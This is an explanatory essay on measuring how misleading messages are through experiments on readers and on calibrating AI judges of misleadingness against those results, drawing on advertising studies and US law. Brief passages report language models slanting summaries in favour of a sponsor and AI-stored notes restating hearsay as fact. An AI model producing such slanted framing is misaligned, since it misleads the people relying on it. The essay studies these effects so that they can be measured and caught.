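# Calibrating AI judgements of misleadingness against experiments on human readers

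## What it means for a message to mislead, and why readers are needed to measure it

A message misleads when it leaves readers believing something that the evidence does not support. It may be a headline, a chart, a conversation or a passage of prose, and it can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a company advertises that its drug "halves the risk of stroke", when 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke without the drug and 1 in 1,000 have one with it. The claim is true, but it leaves out the risk without the drug. Readers who see only the claim cannot tell that the drug spares one person in 1,000, and many will imagine a much larger benefit.

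Researchers can measure how misleading a message is by showing it to people and finding out what they then believe. That takes time and money, so researchers may want to ask a language model instead. Whether the model's answer can replace the readers' responses depends on what both are supposed to measure, and it is easy to measure one of several related properties by mistake.

### True statements, false conclusions

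A fact-checker finds falsehood by comparing a claim with the facts. Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981), in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, looked for misleadingness by comparing the facts with what consumers believe. By this measure, something literally false need not be misleading, as with a fanciful cartoon character that fools nobody. An ad can also mislead by implication. Russo and colleagues cite a made-up commercial that asks listeners if they are tired of winter sniffles, urges them to get through a whole winter without colds, and tells them to take Eradicold pills as directed. No sentence in it asserts that the pills prevent colds, but a listener could hardly miss the suggestion that they do.

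Philosophers of language call this kind of suggestion *implicature*, H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker means beyond what the words say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." Her answer implies that she isn't going, but she doesn't say so. If she is going, she has misled him but has not lied. Other implicatures usually accompany a particular form of words. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, although a speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "indeed, all do". The drug company could similarly cancel the suggestion of a large benefit by printing the two risks next to the word "halves".

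Checking the logic of a message does not catch misleading implications. Some automated fact-checking systems translate a claim into formal logic and test whether it follows from verified premises. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) collects sentences that would pass such a test and still mislead. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows that tariffs for France or for some other European countries will rise by 10%. But people who read the second sentence conclude that other countries may face a rise, and the premise gives no grounds for that. Similarly, people who read "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" infer that the fight came first, and often that it was the reason for the decision. If John decided before the fight, the sentence is still true, but readers get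 the order of events wrong.

A theory of implicature can predict which conclusion a sentence invites, but not how many readers will draw it or how wrong they will be. The word "halves" fits a fall from 20 strokes in 1,000 to 10 as well as one from 200 to 100, and which one a reader pictures depends on how common they already think strokes are.

### Deception and persuasion

Deception, on most definitions, requires something of the speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports, many philosophers hold that nobody deceives by accident, and they keep "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication*, nest one idea inside the other. To mislead people is to represent something false as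 true, by statement or by omission, and so cause them to believe it. To deceive them is to do the same while not believing it oneself, and with the aim that they should. A copywriter who chose "halves" because "one fewer in a thousand" looked feeble has deceived readers with a true statement, which philosophers call a palter. A copywriter who never gave it a thought has only misled them. The readers' mistake is the same size either way. (US advertising law muddies the vocabulary, since it calls an advertisement "deceptive" without requiring proof of intent.)

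The difference between deceptive and misleading matters when choosing a dataset to test a model on. In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) asked German speakers to write arguments for statements that people disagree about, and afterwards asked the writers what they believed. Their corpus, DeFaBel, labels an argument deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. Of the 1,031 texts, 217 argue for a true statement and count as deceptive, while another 229 argue for a false one and count as non-deceptive. One participant argued that camels store fat in their humps without believing it. Anyone convinced by that "deceptive" text would be better informed. Another participant believed that an earthworm cut in two becomes two earthworms and explained how, and anyone convinced by that "non-deceptive" text would be wrong. The corpus is useful for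 studying how people write against their own beliefs, but as a test of misleadingness it would give the wrong answer on both texts.

Persuading people also differs from misleading them, since a message can move people towards the truth. Russo and colleagues tested ten magazine advertisements by asking people about one legitimate and one suspect claim in each. People who had seen the advertisement answered 73% of the questions about legitimate claims correctly, compared with 44% for people who had not. A single advertisement can both inform and mislead. One for the Chevrolet Nova showed a car with white-striped tyres and other extras above a price that did not include them, though the text gave the price of each extra. Of the people who had seen it, 90% answered correctly about its main theme, that the car was cheap but rugged, compared with 35% of those who had not. But 65% of the people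 who had seen it were wrong in the advertiser's favour about the price of the car in the picture, compared with none of those who had not. A judge that penalised persuasive force would mark this advertisement down for informing people about the car as much as for misinforming them about the price.

### A gap that only readers can show

From here on, misleadingness means the gap between the conclusion a message encourages and the conclusion that the relevant evidence and context warrant. (Yi (2026) uses a very similar definition in *RCMN*, a dataset of fact-checked public claims.) The warranted conclusion, or *warranted belief*, is the reference point. For the stroke drug, it is that one person in a thousand avoids a stroke. Misleadingness in this sense doesn't depend on the speaker's motives or on whether the individual sentences are true. It does depend on an audience, because a message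 has to encourage a conclusion in someone.

Whether a message misleads depends partly on who reads it. A neurologist who knows the baseline risk can read "halves the risk of stroke" and make no error. *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* (Johar, 1995) found that advertisements with inconspicuous qualifications deceived only the less involved consumers, who had less of a stake in processing the details. The US Federal Trade Commission's standard also depends on the audience. Its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* takes the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably or, where an advertiser targets a particular group, of a reasonable member of that group. A later Commission statement in the Federal Register (2016) adds that the overall "net impression" is what counts. A figure for how misleading a message is therefore has to come with a description of the people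 it misleads.

It is also not enough to find that readers hold a false belief after seeing the message. Russo and colleagues tested an advertisement that called granola bars "wholesome". The bars supplied on average 2% of the recommended daily allowance of eight nutrients, but 82% of people who saw the advertisement put the figure above 5%. So did 87% of people who had not seen it, because people already thought granola was good for them. The choice of comparison matters, however, as only 56% made the mistake after seeing a version without "wholesome". On that basis, the researchers concluded that the advertiser was exploiting a misconception it had not created. The groups had only 15 to 17 people each, so the percentages are rough, but a comparison is needed whatever the exact figures. Readers' errors have to be compared with those of a *comparison group* of similar people, assigned at random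 to see no message, an unrelated one, or a *corrected version* that no longer invites the false conclusion.

### Three kinds of human data

In studies that test a model against "human ground truth", the term can refer to expert annotation, ratings by ordinary readers, or measured changes in what readers believe, which are suited to different questions.

An expert annotator reads the message alongside the evidence and labels what is wrong with it. For the stroke advertisement, the label might be "omits the baseline risk". Unlike most readers, experts know what the evidence warrants, and they can explain how a distortion works. But they can only predict how readers will interpret the message, so they may flag an omission that misleads nobody or accept a phrase that half the public misreads. Measurements of the text have the same limit. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave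 language models six fixed facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and compared neutral summaries with ones written for an institution that wanted, say, more customers. The models rarely dropped adverse facts, but they tended to put favourable ones earlier and to word the facts in the institution's favour, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". This is good evidence of slant in the text, but measuring how much the word "just" changes anyone's estimate of the cost requires readers.

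A *direct rating* is a person's answer to the question "how misleading is this?" It is easy to collect and records whether a message strikes people as misleading. But a person who has been misled does not know it. Someone whom the advertisement has convinced that the stroke drug saves a hundred people in a thousand has no reason to rate the advertisement as misleading. A reader who distrusts all drug advertising may rate it as very misleading without having changed a single belief. Direct ratings could therefore be lowest for the messages that mislead people most.

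Measuring a message's effect on beliefs avoids that problem because readers don't have to judge whether they were misled. The experimenter randomly assigns people to see the message or a comparison, then asks a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of 1,000 people who take a drug avoid a stroke because of it. From here on, the misleadingness score is roughly the average error of those who saw the message minus the average error of the comparison group. Paquin and colleagues ran this type of experiment with a website for a fictitious weight-loss drug that works only alongside a diet. They compared a version whose headline mentioned the diet with one whose headline was accurate but left it out. Results from the first version also show why a comparison group is necessary, since 15% of the people who saw it reported reading that the drug was all they needed, a claim that appeared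 nowhere on the page.

Belief measurements also have limits. They cover only the questions researchers ask and the people they recruit, and they need a defensible warranted belief to score answers against. Asking a question can also cause the error it is meant to detect. Johar found that less involved consumers may infer an advertisement's implied claim only when the researcher asks about it, and then look as if the advertisement had deceived them. Even so, measuring beliefs is the only one of the three methods that observes what the definition describes, so it is the natural standard to fit a model to.

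### Why people want an AI judge

An *AI judge* is a language model asked to score a text, here for how misleading it is. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes two uses for one. The first is "rhetoric highlighting", software that would underline persuasive but misleading sentences as people read or write. The second is testing AI systems' own statements, including in a "pedantic mode" that extracts every claim a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the system and checks each against sources. Nobody can recruit a few hundred readers for each sentence on the web. Forethought estimates that using a model to annotate an hour's reading, about 600 sentences at five model calls each, would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds at late-2025 prices. That is too expensive for most casual reading but far cheaper than an experiment. Testing against a "careful reader" is also a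 choice, because a system could pass on every claim and still mislead people who read in a hurry.

Early evidence suggests that the obvious way to build a judge, asking a model outright whether a message misleads, can go wrong. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies notes that AI systems store for later use, which can restate hearsay as fact. A human labeller and an AI judge answered the same question, whether a note would mislead someone reading it later. On real notes, the judge was almost always right when it flagged one, but it missed 14 of the 20 that the labeller had flagged. Its explanations repeatedly mentioned that the core fact had survived, so it had in effect judged whether the note was accurate rather than whether it would mislead a reader. A larger model did somewhat better, and another prompt might do better still.

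To get round this, Chan and colleagues propose having the model list the inferences readers are likely to draw, then checking each against the evidence and scoring the message by the share that hold up. This method starts with what readers infer, but in its basic form it counts an inference that nearly everyone draws the same as one that hardly anyone draws. Weighting inferences by how many readers draw them requires data from readers.

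### Agreement, correlation and calibration

Published comparisons of AI judges with people often report *agreement*, the share of cases in which both reach the same verdict. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark on video misinformation, used AI judges to decide whether a model had correctly identified a particular manipulation. On one model's answers, the judges matched the majority of three human annotators in 94.5% of 182 decisions. Some agreement happens by chance, since two parties flipping coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and here it was 0.886. The correction matters more when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95 advertisements in 100 are harmless, a judge that passes all of them will agree 95% of the time with a human panel that makes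 no mistakes, but its kappa will be zero.

Misleadingness comes in degrees, so measuring agreement between an AI judge and readers requires cut-offs for what counts as misleading. In an invented example, experiments find that three advertisements inflate readers' estimates of a drug's benefit by 5, 10 and 20 people per thousand, and a judge scores them 50, 60 and 80 out of 100. The correlation is perfect, because each extra person of error adds exactly two points, but agreement depends on the cut-offs. If an effect above 8 counts as misleading, a judge that flags scores above 55 agrees with the readers on all three advertisements, while the same judge with a cut-off of 45 wrongly flags the mildest.

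Interpreting a score of 60 requires *calibration*, which neither figure provides. Calibration fits the judge's scores to the reader scale so that a given score corresponds to a known average effect. In this toy case, subtracting 40 and halving the result converts a score of 60 to an average overestimate of 10 people per thousand. Forecasters use the word in a related sense, for probabilities that match how often things happen, and Forethought uses it that way too. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a judge that gave every advertisement the average effect, about 12, would be right on average but could not distinguish the worst of the three from the mildest.

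## Turning readers' beliefs into a misleadingness score

To score a message, a researcher first chooses a proposition that it may suggest to readers. For the stroke advertisement, this could be "at least 1 in 100 people who take this drug avoid a stroke because of it". The researcher then sets the warranted belief in that proposition, *w*, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Since the drug prevents a stroke in only 1 in 1,000 people who take it, *w* = 0.

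The rest comes from readers. The researcher assigns them at random to see the message or a comparison, then asks how likely the proposition is to be true. Each reader's answer, on the same scale, is a belief, *b*. The distance between *b* and *w*, written |*b* − *w*|, is that reader's error. The misleadingness score, *M*, is the difference between two average errors:

*M* = mean |*b* − *w*| with the message − mean |*b* − *w*| in the comparison group

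Suppose the average belief is 0.20 among people who see no message, 0.55 among people who see the advertisement, and 0.10 among people who see a corrected version that prints both risks. Because *w* is 0, each reader's error equals their belief. The score is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 against no message and 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 against the corrected version. A score of zero would mean that the advertisement left readers as wrong as the comparison group, and a negative score would mean that it left them less wrong.

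The score depends on both the message and the proposition. If the researcher had asked whether the drug prevents any strokes, the warranted belief would be 1, and the advertisement would probably raise belief, so its score would be negative. Averaging the two scores would let what readers learned cancel out what they got wrong, so it is better to report them separately, as Russo and colleagues did for the legitimate and suspect claims in their magazine advertisements.

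The proposition also sets a threshold, which discards information. One reader may think the drug spares 1 person in 50 and another that it spares 1 in 3, yet both can be certain that it spares at least 1 in 100. Asking readers how many people per thousand the drug spares would preserve the difference. But we can't compare an error in people per thousand with an error in calories or dollars, whereas a 0 to 1 scale of belief works for any proposition.

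### Comparison with no message or with a corrected one

The score of 0.35 measures how much error the advertisement added. The score of 0.45 measures how much error would disappear if the company ran the corrected version instead. The extra 0.10 is error that people had before they saw any advertisement and that the corrected version would have removed by lowering average belief from 0.20 to 0.10.

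Russo and colleagues made both comparisons for all ten of their advertisements. They recorded the share of people who were wrong in the advertiser's favour. For instance, an advertisement for Dole bananas said that a banana has about 85 calories, when a medium one has 101. Someone who answered 70 counted as misled, but someone who answered 130 did not, because Dole had every incentive to correct that mistake. The table shows the percentage of people misled in each group for five of the advertisements, with differences in percentage points.

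| Advertisement and false belief | No advertisement | Original | Corrected | Original minus none | Original minus corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Nova (price of the car shown) | 0 | 65 | 16 | +65 | +49 |
| Dole bananas (calories) | 44 | 92 | 20 | +48 | +72 |
| Carlton cigarettes (tar in rival brands) | 94 | 92 | 40 | −2 | +52 |
| Diet Imperial margarine (use in baking) | 85 | 100 | 24 | +15 | +76 |
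| Kellogg's cereal (nutrition) | 60 | 88 | 92 | +28 | −4 |
| Average of all ten | 62 | 80 | 50 | +18 | +30 |

Only the Nova and Dole advertisements produced significantly more false belief than seeing no advertisement. The researchers call these two "incrementally" misleading, meaning they created or increased a false belief. The evidence against the Dole advertisement is especially good, because half of the people who saw it answered 85, the exact figure it printed, compared with 1 of the 36 who had not seen it.

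The comparison with corrected versions identified those two advertisements as misleading, as well as those for Carlton, Diet Imperial, Tang and the granola bars. The researchers call these last four "exploitively" misleading because the advertiser relied on a false belief that people already held. Carlton's advertisement truthfully said that its cigarettes were lowest in tar, but its list of rivals left out the next lowest. Nearly everyone already believed, falsely, that no rival came close to Carlton on tar, so the list could hardly make that belief more common. When the researchers substituted a list of the brands that really were lowest, the share of people who believed this fell to 40%.

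If a misconception is common enough, comparing people who saw a message with people who saw none cannot detect much. 85% of people already thought they could bake with Diet Imperial, so no advertisement could have raised that figure by more than 15 points. A low score on this comparison may therefore mean that the message is harmless, or only that few people were left for it to mislead.

Comparison with a corrected version has a different weakness, because the score depends on how somebody writes the correction. Russo and colleagues distinguish corrections that supply the missing facts from those that only remove the misleading part. For the stroke drug, one correction would print both risks, while another would replace "halves" with "reduces". The first will usually give the higher score, and it can give a positive score to an advertisement that suggests nothing false. For example, an advertisement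 that showed only the drug's name and left average belief at 0.20 would score 0.10 against the version with both risks, because it didn't tell readers something they didn't know.

Advertisers could object on similar grounds that the comparison obliges them to educate the public. The researchers call this argument groundless. They say regulators often have good reason to require a warning, and that whether to require one depends on how much harm the false belief does, which is separate from whether the advertisement misleads. That is a fair answer about regulation, but a very informative correction can still inflate the score. The researchers also recommend, as the more conservative test, a correction that only removes the misleading part. This deals with the problem when there is something to remove, but Diet Imperial's advertisement never mentioned baking, so the only possible correction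 was to add "Do not use in baking".

The granola bar results show how uncertain a conservative test can be. Deleting "wholesome" gave readers no new facts about nutrition, yet they overestimated the bars' nutritional value less often than people who saw no advertisement. Perhaps readers noticed that the advertiser made no nutritional claim and drew their own conclusions, but the difference may also be due to chance. The groups were so small that even the difference between the original and corrected versions has a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard.

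A correction should also leave the legitimate message intact, because an advertisement that communicated nothing would produce fewer false beliefs too. Russo and colleagues checked for this by asking about legitimate claims, and people who saw the corrected advertisements did as well on these questions, on average, as people who saw the originals. They had picked advertisements in which the legitimate and misleading claims were easy to separate. As a counterexample, they invented Efficax, a painkiller that relieves every common pain but one. The better an advertisement conveys how powerful Efficax is, the more people will assume that it treats the remaining pain too, even if a disclaimer says otherwise. Any correction would weaken the true belief along with the false one, so the researchers don't apply the test to such cases.

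Corrections can also fail. For the Kellogg's advertisement and three others, about as many people held the false belief after seeing the corrected version as after seeing the original. Either the original wasn't exploiting that belief or the correction didn't work, and the comparison alone can't show which. For Kellogg's and Cheerios, the researchers had other evidence that the correction had failed.

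The right comparison depends on the purpose. An editor choosing between two wordings needs the score measured against the corrected version, while someone deciding whether readers would be better off without the message needs the score measured against no message. Anyone publishing a score should state which comparison it uses and, if it uses a corrected version, include the wording of that version.

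### What the average leaves out

The formula calculates each reader's error before averaging, because averaging beliefs first can cancel out errors in opposite directions. Suppose that trials of another drug conflict so evenly that the warranted belief in "this drug prevents strokes" is 0.5, and a headline about the trials leaves half its readers at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9. Their average belief is 0.5, which appears to show no error, but every reader is off by 0.4, so the average error is 0.4. If everyone in the comparison group believed 0.5, the headline's misleadingness score would also be 0.4, even though the headline had not changed the average belief.

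When *w* is 0 or 1, as in the stroke example, all readers' beliefs are on the same side of it, so the order makes no difference. When some beliefs are above *w* and others below, averaging them first understates the error.

A score also doesn't show how many people a message misled. Suppose an advertisement raises readers' average belief in a false proposition from 0.20 to 0.55, giving a score of 0.35. Every reader's belief might have risen from 0.20 to 0.55. Or 20% of readers might have been certain of the proposition without the advertisement and 55% with it, while everyone else was certain it was false. If a reader counts as misled when their belief is above 0.5, the share misled rises from 0% to 100% in the first case and from 20% to 55% in the second.

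Russo and colleagues used the share of people misled because it is easy to understand and to compare across products. They acknowledged that this measure ignores the size of each error. If a rival cigarette contains 1 mg of tar, someone who thinks it contains 2 mg counts the same as someone who thinks it contains 10 mg. Measuring the size of each error gets more information from the same number of people. Reporting the share misled alongside the average error would give readers of the study the advantages of both measures, provided that the researcher chooses the cut-off for counting someone as misled before seeing the data.

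Even the share misled is a net figure. Each person sees either the advertisement or the comparison, so we can't observe what the same person would have believed in the other group. If 20% of readers are wrong without the advertisement and 55% are wrong with it, the advertisement could have misled 35% and helped nobody, or misled 55% and corrected the 20% who would otherwise have been wrong. The experiment shows only that the share made worse off is between 35% and 55%. Questioning the same people before and after they see the message would track individual changes, but the first round of questions may alter how they read it.

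### Advertising surveys in American law

American courts and regulators have long used surveys to find out whether advertisements mislead. Sixty years ago, it was unsettled whether surveys were acceptable evidence, according to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a manual for judges. Courts now accept them on many subjects, including how consumers would have interpreted an allegedly misleading advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not require such evidence, but Andrews and Maronick (1995) report that it often carries substantial weight in cases about implied claims.

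The usual design resembles the comparison with a corrected version. IMS Legal, a litigation consultancy, describes a test group that sees the real advertisement and a control group that sees a version with the disputed feature changed or removed. If 30% of the test group and 12% of the control group come away with the false claim, the net share deceived is the difference, 18%. *Control Foundations*, a text on litigation surveys, cites a 2000 Texas case in which the court considered the lack of a control the most significant challenge to the survey.

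The FTC's 1983 statement treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" about something that matters to their choices, but it gives no percentage. An advertisement can be deceptive under this standard even if most people understand it correctly, or if its main message is accurate and only a secondary one is false. But the FTC doesn't hold advertisers responsible for every misunderstanding. Its statement quotes an earlier case on the "few misguided souls" who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The standard for implied claims is similarly vague under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that companies use to sue competitors for false advertising. *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys* gives it as "a not insubstantial number of consumers".

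Russo and colleagues argue that no fixed percentage cut-off could be right, because it would mix up whether an advertisement misleads with how much that matters. An error that affects 5% of people might be trivial in an advertisement for a snack but intolerable in one for a heart drug. The misleadingness score has the same limitation. It measures how far readers' beliefs moved from the warranted one, but not the harm, so someone has to judge the harm separately.

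Legal surveys also differ from the score by measuring interpretation rather than belief. According to a guide in the National Law Review, a survey in a false advertising dispute should ask what people think the advertisement says about the product, not what they believe about the product. Advertisers are responsible for how reasonable people interpret their words, so people's prior beliefs are a source of bias. Someone who thinks the stroke advertisement promises a large benefit but doesn't believe it counts towards the share deceived in such a survey, although they have made no error under the misleadingness score. Litigation surveys are therefore useful evidence of what a message conveys, but they don't measure *M*.

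Courts have also had to decide whether exploiting a false belief is as bad as creating one. *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH*, published by FindLaw, is a federal appeals court's 2016 ruling on a home pregnancy test that estimated "weeks since ovulation". Doctors count a pregnancy from the last menstrual period, about two weeks earlier, so the test gave a lower number than a doctor would. In a survey of people who had seen the revised package, 16.0% or 17.3% (both figures appear in the ruling) thought that the test estimated weeks of pregnancy and that its estimate was the same as a doctor's.

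The manufacturer objected that the survey did not separate the package's effect from people's prior ignorance. The judges agreed that prior ignorance might explain the answers, but held that it made no difference, because the manufacturer knew how widespread the ignorance was and had done nothing effective to prevent the misunderstanding. In Russo and colleagues' terms, exploiting the belief was enough. But the court could rely on company emails to establish what the manufacturer knew. A researcher scoring thousands of messages will have no similar evidence, and without a comparison group could not tell a package that misleads from one that merely fails to educate.

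### Who decides what readers should believe

The hardest part of the score to defend is *w*. The trial results settle it in the stroke example, but even simple facts can involve a choice. Dole's figure of 85 calories was correct for a small banana, but Russo and colleagues called it false because people would assume a medium one. In the pregnancy case, the implied claim was false because of a medical convention. The doctors' count includes about two weeks in which the woman cannot yet be pregnant, and the test's own figure was closer to the biology.

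Some mistakes about *w* don't affect the score. Suppose the researcher should have set *w* at 0.05 in the stroke example, to allow for some uncertainty in the trial. If every reader's belief is above 0.05, the change lowers the average error by 0.05 in both groups and the score stays the same. The score can change when readers' beliefs lie between the possible values of *w*. Say a message moves everyone from 0.5 to 0.7 on a question that divides experts. If *w* is 0.2, readers' errors grow from 0.3 to 0.5 and the score is 0.2. If *w* is 0.8, their errors shrink from 0.3 to 0.1 and the score is −0.2. Whether the message counts as misleading or informative therefore depends on which experts' view the researcher adopts.

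One option is to score only propositions with a checkable answer, as Russo and colleagues did. They chose advertisements with a verifiable discrepancy between claim and fact, relying on decisions by an industry regulator, a proposed FTC rule on nutritional claims and their own judgement. This makes the score easier to defend, but it excludes many subjects on which people most want to know whether they are being misled, such as the likely effects of a policy.

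Another option is to adopt an official standard. For example, a regulator can define how nutritious a food must be before its maker may call it nutritious, and anyone can then check the claim against that definition. The researcher no longer has to decide where to set the threshold, but anything arbitrary or out of date in the standard will affect the score. On a politically contested question, readers who distrust the institution that set the standard will also distrust the score.

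If there is no standard, the researcher can set *w* to the average of the probabilities given by a panel of experts. This works well if the experts roughly agree. If half say 0.2 and half say 0.8, the average of 0.5 is a view none of them holds, and choosing a different panel could reverse the sign of the score. Russo and colleagues point out that each side of an important issue can usually find experts to support it. In such cases, it is more honest to calculate the score for each camp's value of *w* and publish the range. If the range includes zero, the experiment has shown that the message persuades people, but not that it misleads them.

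Changing the proposition can also help. The FTC considers an advertisement deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for an objective claim, because making such a claim implies that there are grounds for it. A researcher can likewise ask readers about the evidence, replacing "this supplement improves memory" with "good studies have found that this supplement improves memory". If there are no such studies, *w* is 0 even though nobody knows whether the supplement works. But readers may believe that it works without having a view about studies, and this question would not detect that belief.

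Evaluative claims are harder still. A cigarette advertisement may imply that smoking makes people look sophisticated. Russo and colleagues note that many teenage girls did see cigarettes that way, so the claim was not plainly false, at least among their friends. They suggest testing a factual claim that the evaluative one implies. For "the best stroke drug you can buy", the researcher might ask whether the drug prevented more strokes than its rivals in a direct comparison. The drawback is that the researcher decides which implication to test, and a critic can always say that readers took the phrase differently.

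The remaining option is to leave evaluative propositions unscored. The FTC generally brings no cases over claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or over exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. It makes exceptions for exaggerations that people do take seriously, such as a seller's description of a television antenna as an "electronic miracle". A dataset that leaves out evaluative propositions will be more reliable, but a judge fitted to it won't be calibrated on them. Whichever option researchers choose, they should fix *w* before collecting responses, because it is tempting to settle doubtful cases in whichever direction produces a clear result.

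### Asking people directly

Researchers can instead ask readers directly how misleading a message is. This requires no proposition, warranted belief or comparison group, and the answers can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about. The drawback is that misled readers don't know they have been misled.

The obvious remedy is to tell people the facts before they rate the message. Wilkinson-Ryan did this with 1,501 Americans in *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (2025). Each participant read about an advertisement with a footnote and a customer who got a worse deal than the main text suggested. One advertisement offered a refrigerator for "$499*", with a note in smaller but visible type that the total cost was $623. Of the people who saw this version, 90.5% agreed that it was misleading. Another advertisement claimed that a car insurance policy covered everything. When its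 footnote specifically excluded glass damage, 50% of people called the advertisement misleading, compared with 68.8% when the footnote only referred them to the terms and conditions.

These reactions are sensible, and they suit Wilkinson-Ryan's purpose of finding out what the public regards as misleading. But they are judgements about how a company ought to behave, and the study didn't measure what anyone would have believed about the price after seeing the advertisement. The judgements also varied with age and politics, with older people less likely to find the advertisements misleading and more liberal people more likely. People who found an advertisement misleading tended to blame the customer less, but the correlation was modest (−0.28), and more than half of participants both called the advertisement misleading and blamed the customer.

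A source's perceived motives can affect even whether people judge its statement to be true. In *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) gave people a claim and the facts behind it. In one story, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports that 500 did. Some participants read that the journalist was trying to inform the public accurately, and others that the journalist was trying to make the politician seem more popular. Across 24 stories and 509 participants, the odds that people called a report true were about 13 times higher when the source meant to inform. Participants knew the correct facts in every story, so the difference cannot come from differing beliefs about them. Each participant read stories of both kinds, which may have made the contrast more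 noticeable and the effect larger.

An earlier study in the same paper, described in Handley-Miner and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*, used statements that were accurate but slanted. For example, participants read that 57 of 2 million people who received a COVID-19 vaccine developed temporary heart complications, and then read a news report that "dozens of people" had. The more strongly participants thought the outlet was trying to mislead, the less likely they were to call its report true (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers varied the outlet to change the motives people perceived, but in the full sample this had no significant effect on either judgement, so the study is weaker evidence about cause.

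In both studies, participants judged whether a claim was true, not how misleading it was. Ratings of misleadingness are probably at least as sensitive to motive, because many people use "misleading" as an accusation. Handley-Miner and colleagues also warn that language models trained on human feedback may learn the same conception of truth. An AI judge fitted to direct ratings of misleadingness could similarly learn to recognise sources that people suspect.

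A source's reputation also affects measured beliefs, but the score should capture this effect. Suppose the stroke advertisement comes from a company that readers distrust. They discount the claim, so their average belief rises to 0.30 instead of 0.55. The score relative to no message falls from 0.35 to 0.10 because the advertisement has misled them less, though their direct ratings of how misleading it is would probably go up.

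## Designing the reader experiment

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same advertisement and get different misleadingness scores if one tests hurried students and the other tests retired doctors with time to spare, or if one asks a question that hints at the answer. An experimenter makes these choices roughly in the order below, starting with what to show people.

### Choosing the messages

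Testing natural messages, such as published advertisements or headlines, produces scores for things that people really read. But two published advertisements differ in dozens of ways, so it is hard to tell why one misleads more than the other. Some participants, including people in the comparison group, will also have seen them before. Constructed messages solve both problems, but they may use tricks that no copywriter would use.

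In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write six versions of an answer about each of 120 factual claims, with either little or much supporting detail and in a hesitant, neutral or confident tone. To change the tone, they added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" and left the content alone, so any difference in readers' beliefs between these versions is due to the tone. They controlled detail less tightly. The detailed versions had more citations, facts and statistics all at once, so the experiment can show that detail matters but not which kind.

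A good compromise is to take a natural message and edit one feature, which gives a matched pair. For the stroke advertisement, the second version would add "from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000" and keep everything else the same. Correcting an omission makes the message longer, and readers may skim a longer text. To control for this, the researcher can add a third version with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as how to store the tablets.

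The set of messages should cover different ways of misleading, because an AI judge may recognise one and miss another. "Halves the risk" misleads by omission. Calling the same benefit "dramatic" exaggerates it. "People who take this drug have fewer strokes" invites an unsupported inference, since those people may simply be healthier. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* reports three studies of this kind of inference, in which readers take a statement of correlation to mean that one thing causes the other.

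The set also needs ordinary messages that nobody suspects. Without them, a judge that calls everything misleading will look accurate, and participants who read one dubious advertisement after another will start to look for tricks. An expert or language model choosing "misleading" messages will pick those that look misleading. The experiment will then leave out messages that fool people without arousing suspicion, which are the ones a judge is most likely to miss.

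Random sampling from a defined source, such as every health advertisement in ten magazines over a year, avoids this. If suspicious advertisements are rare, the researcher can include extra ones and correct for it by weighting the results. For example, if suspicious advertisements make up 5% of the source but half of the sample, each one gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 in any overall average, and each ordinary one gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

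### Separate groups or repeated questions

In the simplest design, each reader sees one version of the message and answers once. Readers get no hint of what the study is about, but the results are noisy because people start with very different beliefs. A before-and-after design asks the same question before and after the message, which accounts for each reader's starting beliefs. But the first question may change how people read. Someone who has just estimated how many people in 1,000 the drug spares will notice that the advertisement omits that number.

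Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six experiments and found no significant difference in the measured effects. Many researchers then adopted repeated questions. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger test, with 13,163 American adults, and assigned the design at random. In their three before-and-after experiments, on foreign aid, drug imports and genetically modified organisms, asking the question beforehand as well made the measured effects about 21% smaller on average. It also cut the standard errors, which measure how far chance is likely to move an estimate, by 31% to 48%.

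Whether asking twice is worth the bias depends on the size of the effect. Let *s* be the standard error with separate groups and *E* the true effect. Asking twice gives a bias of about 0.21*E* and, at the median reduction of 41%, a standard error of 0.59*s*. The expected squared error is then (0.21*E*)² + (0.59*s*)², compared with *s*² for separate groups. Asking twice is more accurate when *E* is less than about 3.8 times *s*. It therefore suits small studies and weak effects, while separate groups are better for a large study of a strongly misleading message.

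The bias matters more for fitting an AI judge than this calculation suggests. The reductions in these three experiments ranged from 10% to 56% across topics and samples. Some of that spread is chance, but a researcher can't count on a single correction factor. If every score shrank by the same fifth, the ranking of messages would stay the same and the researcher could scale the scores back up.

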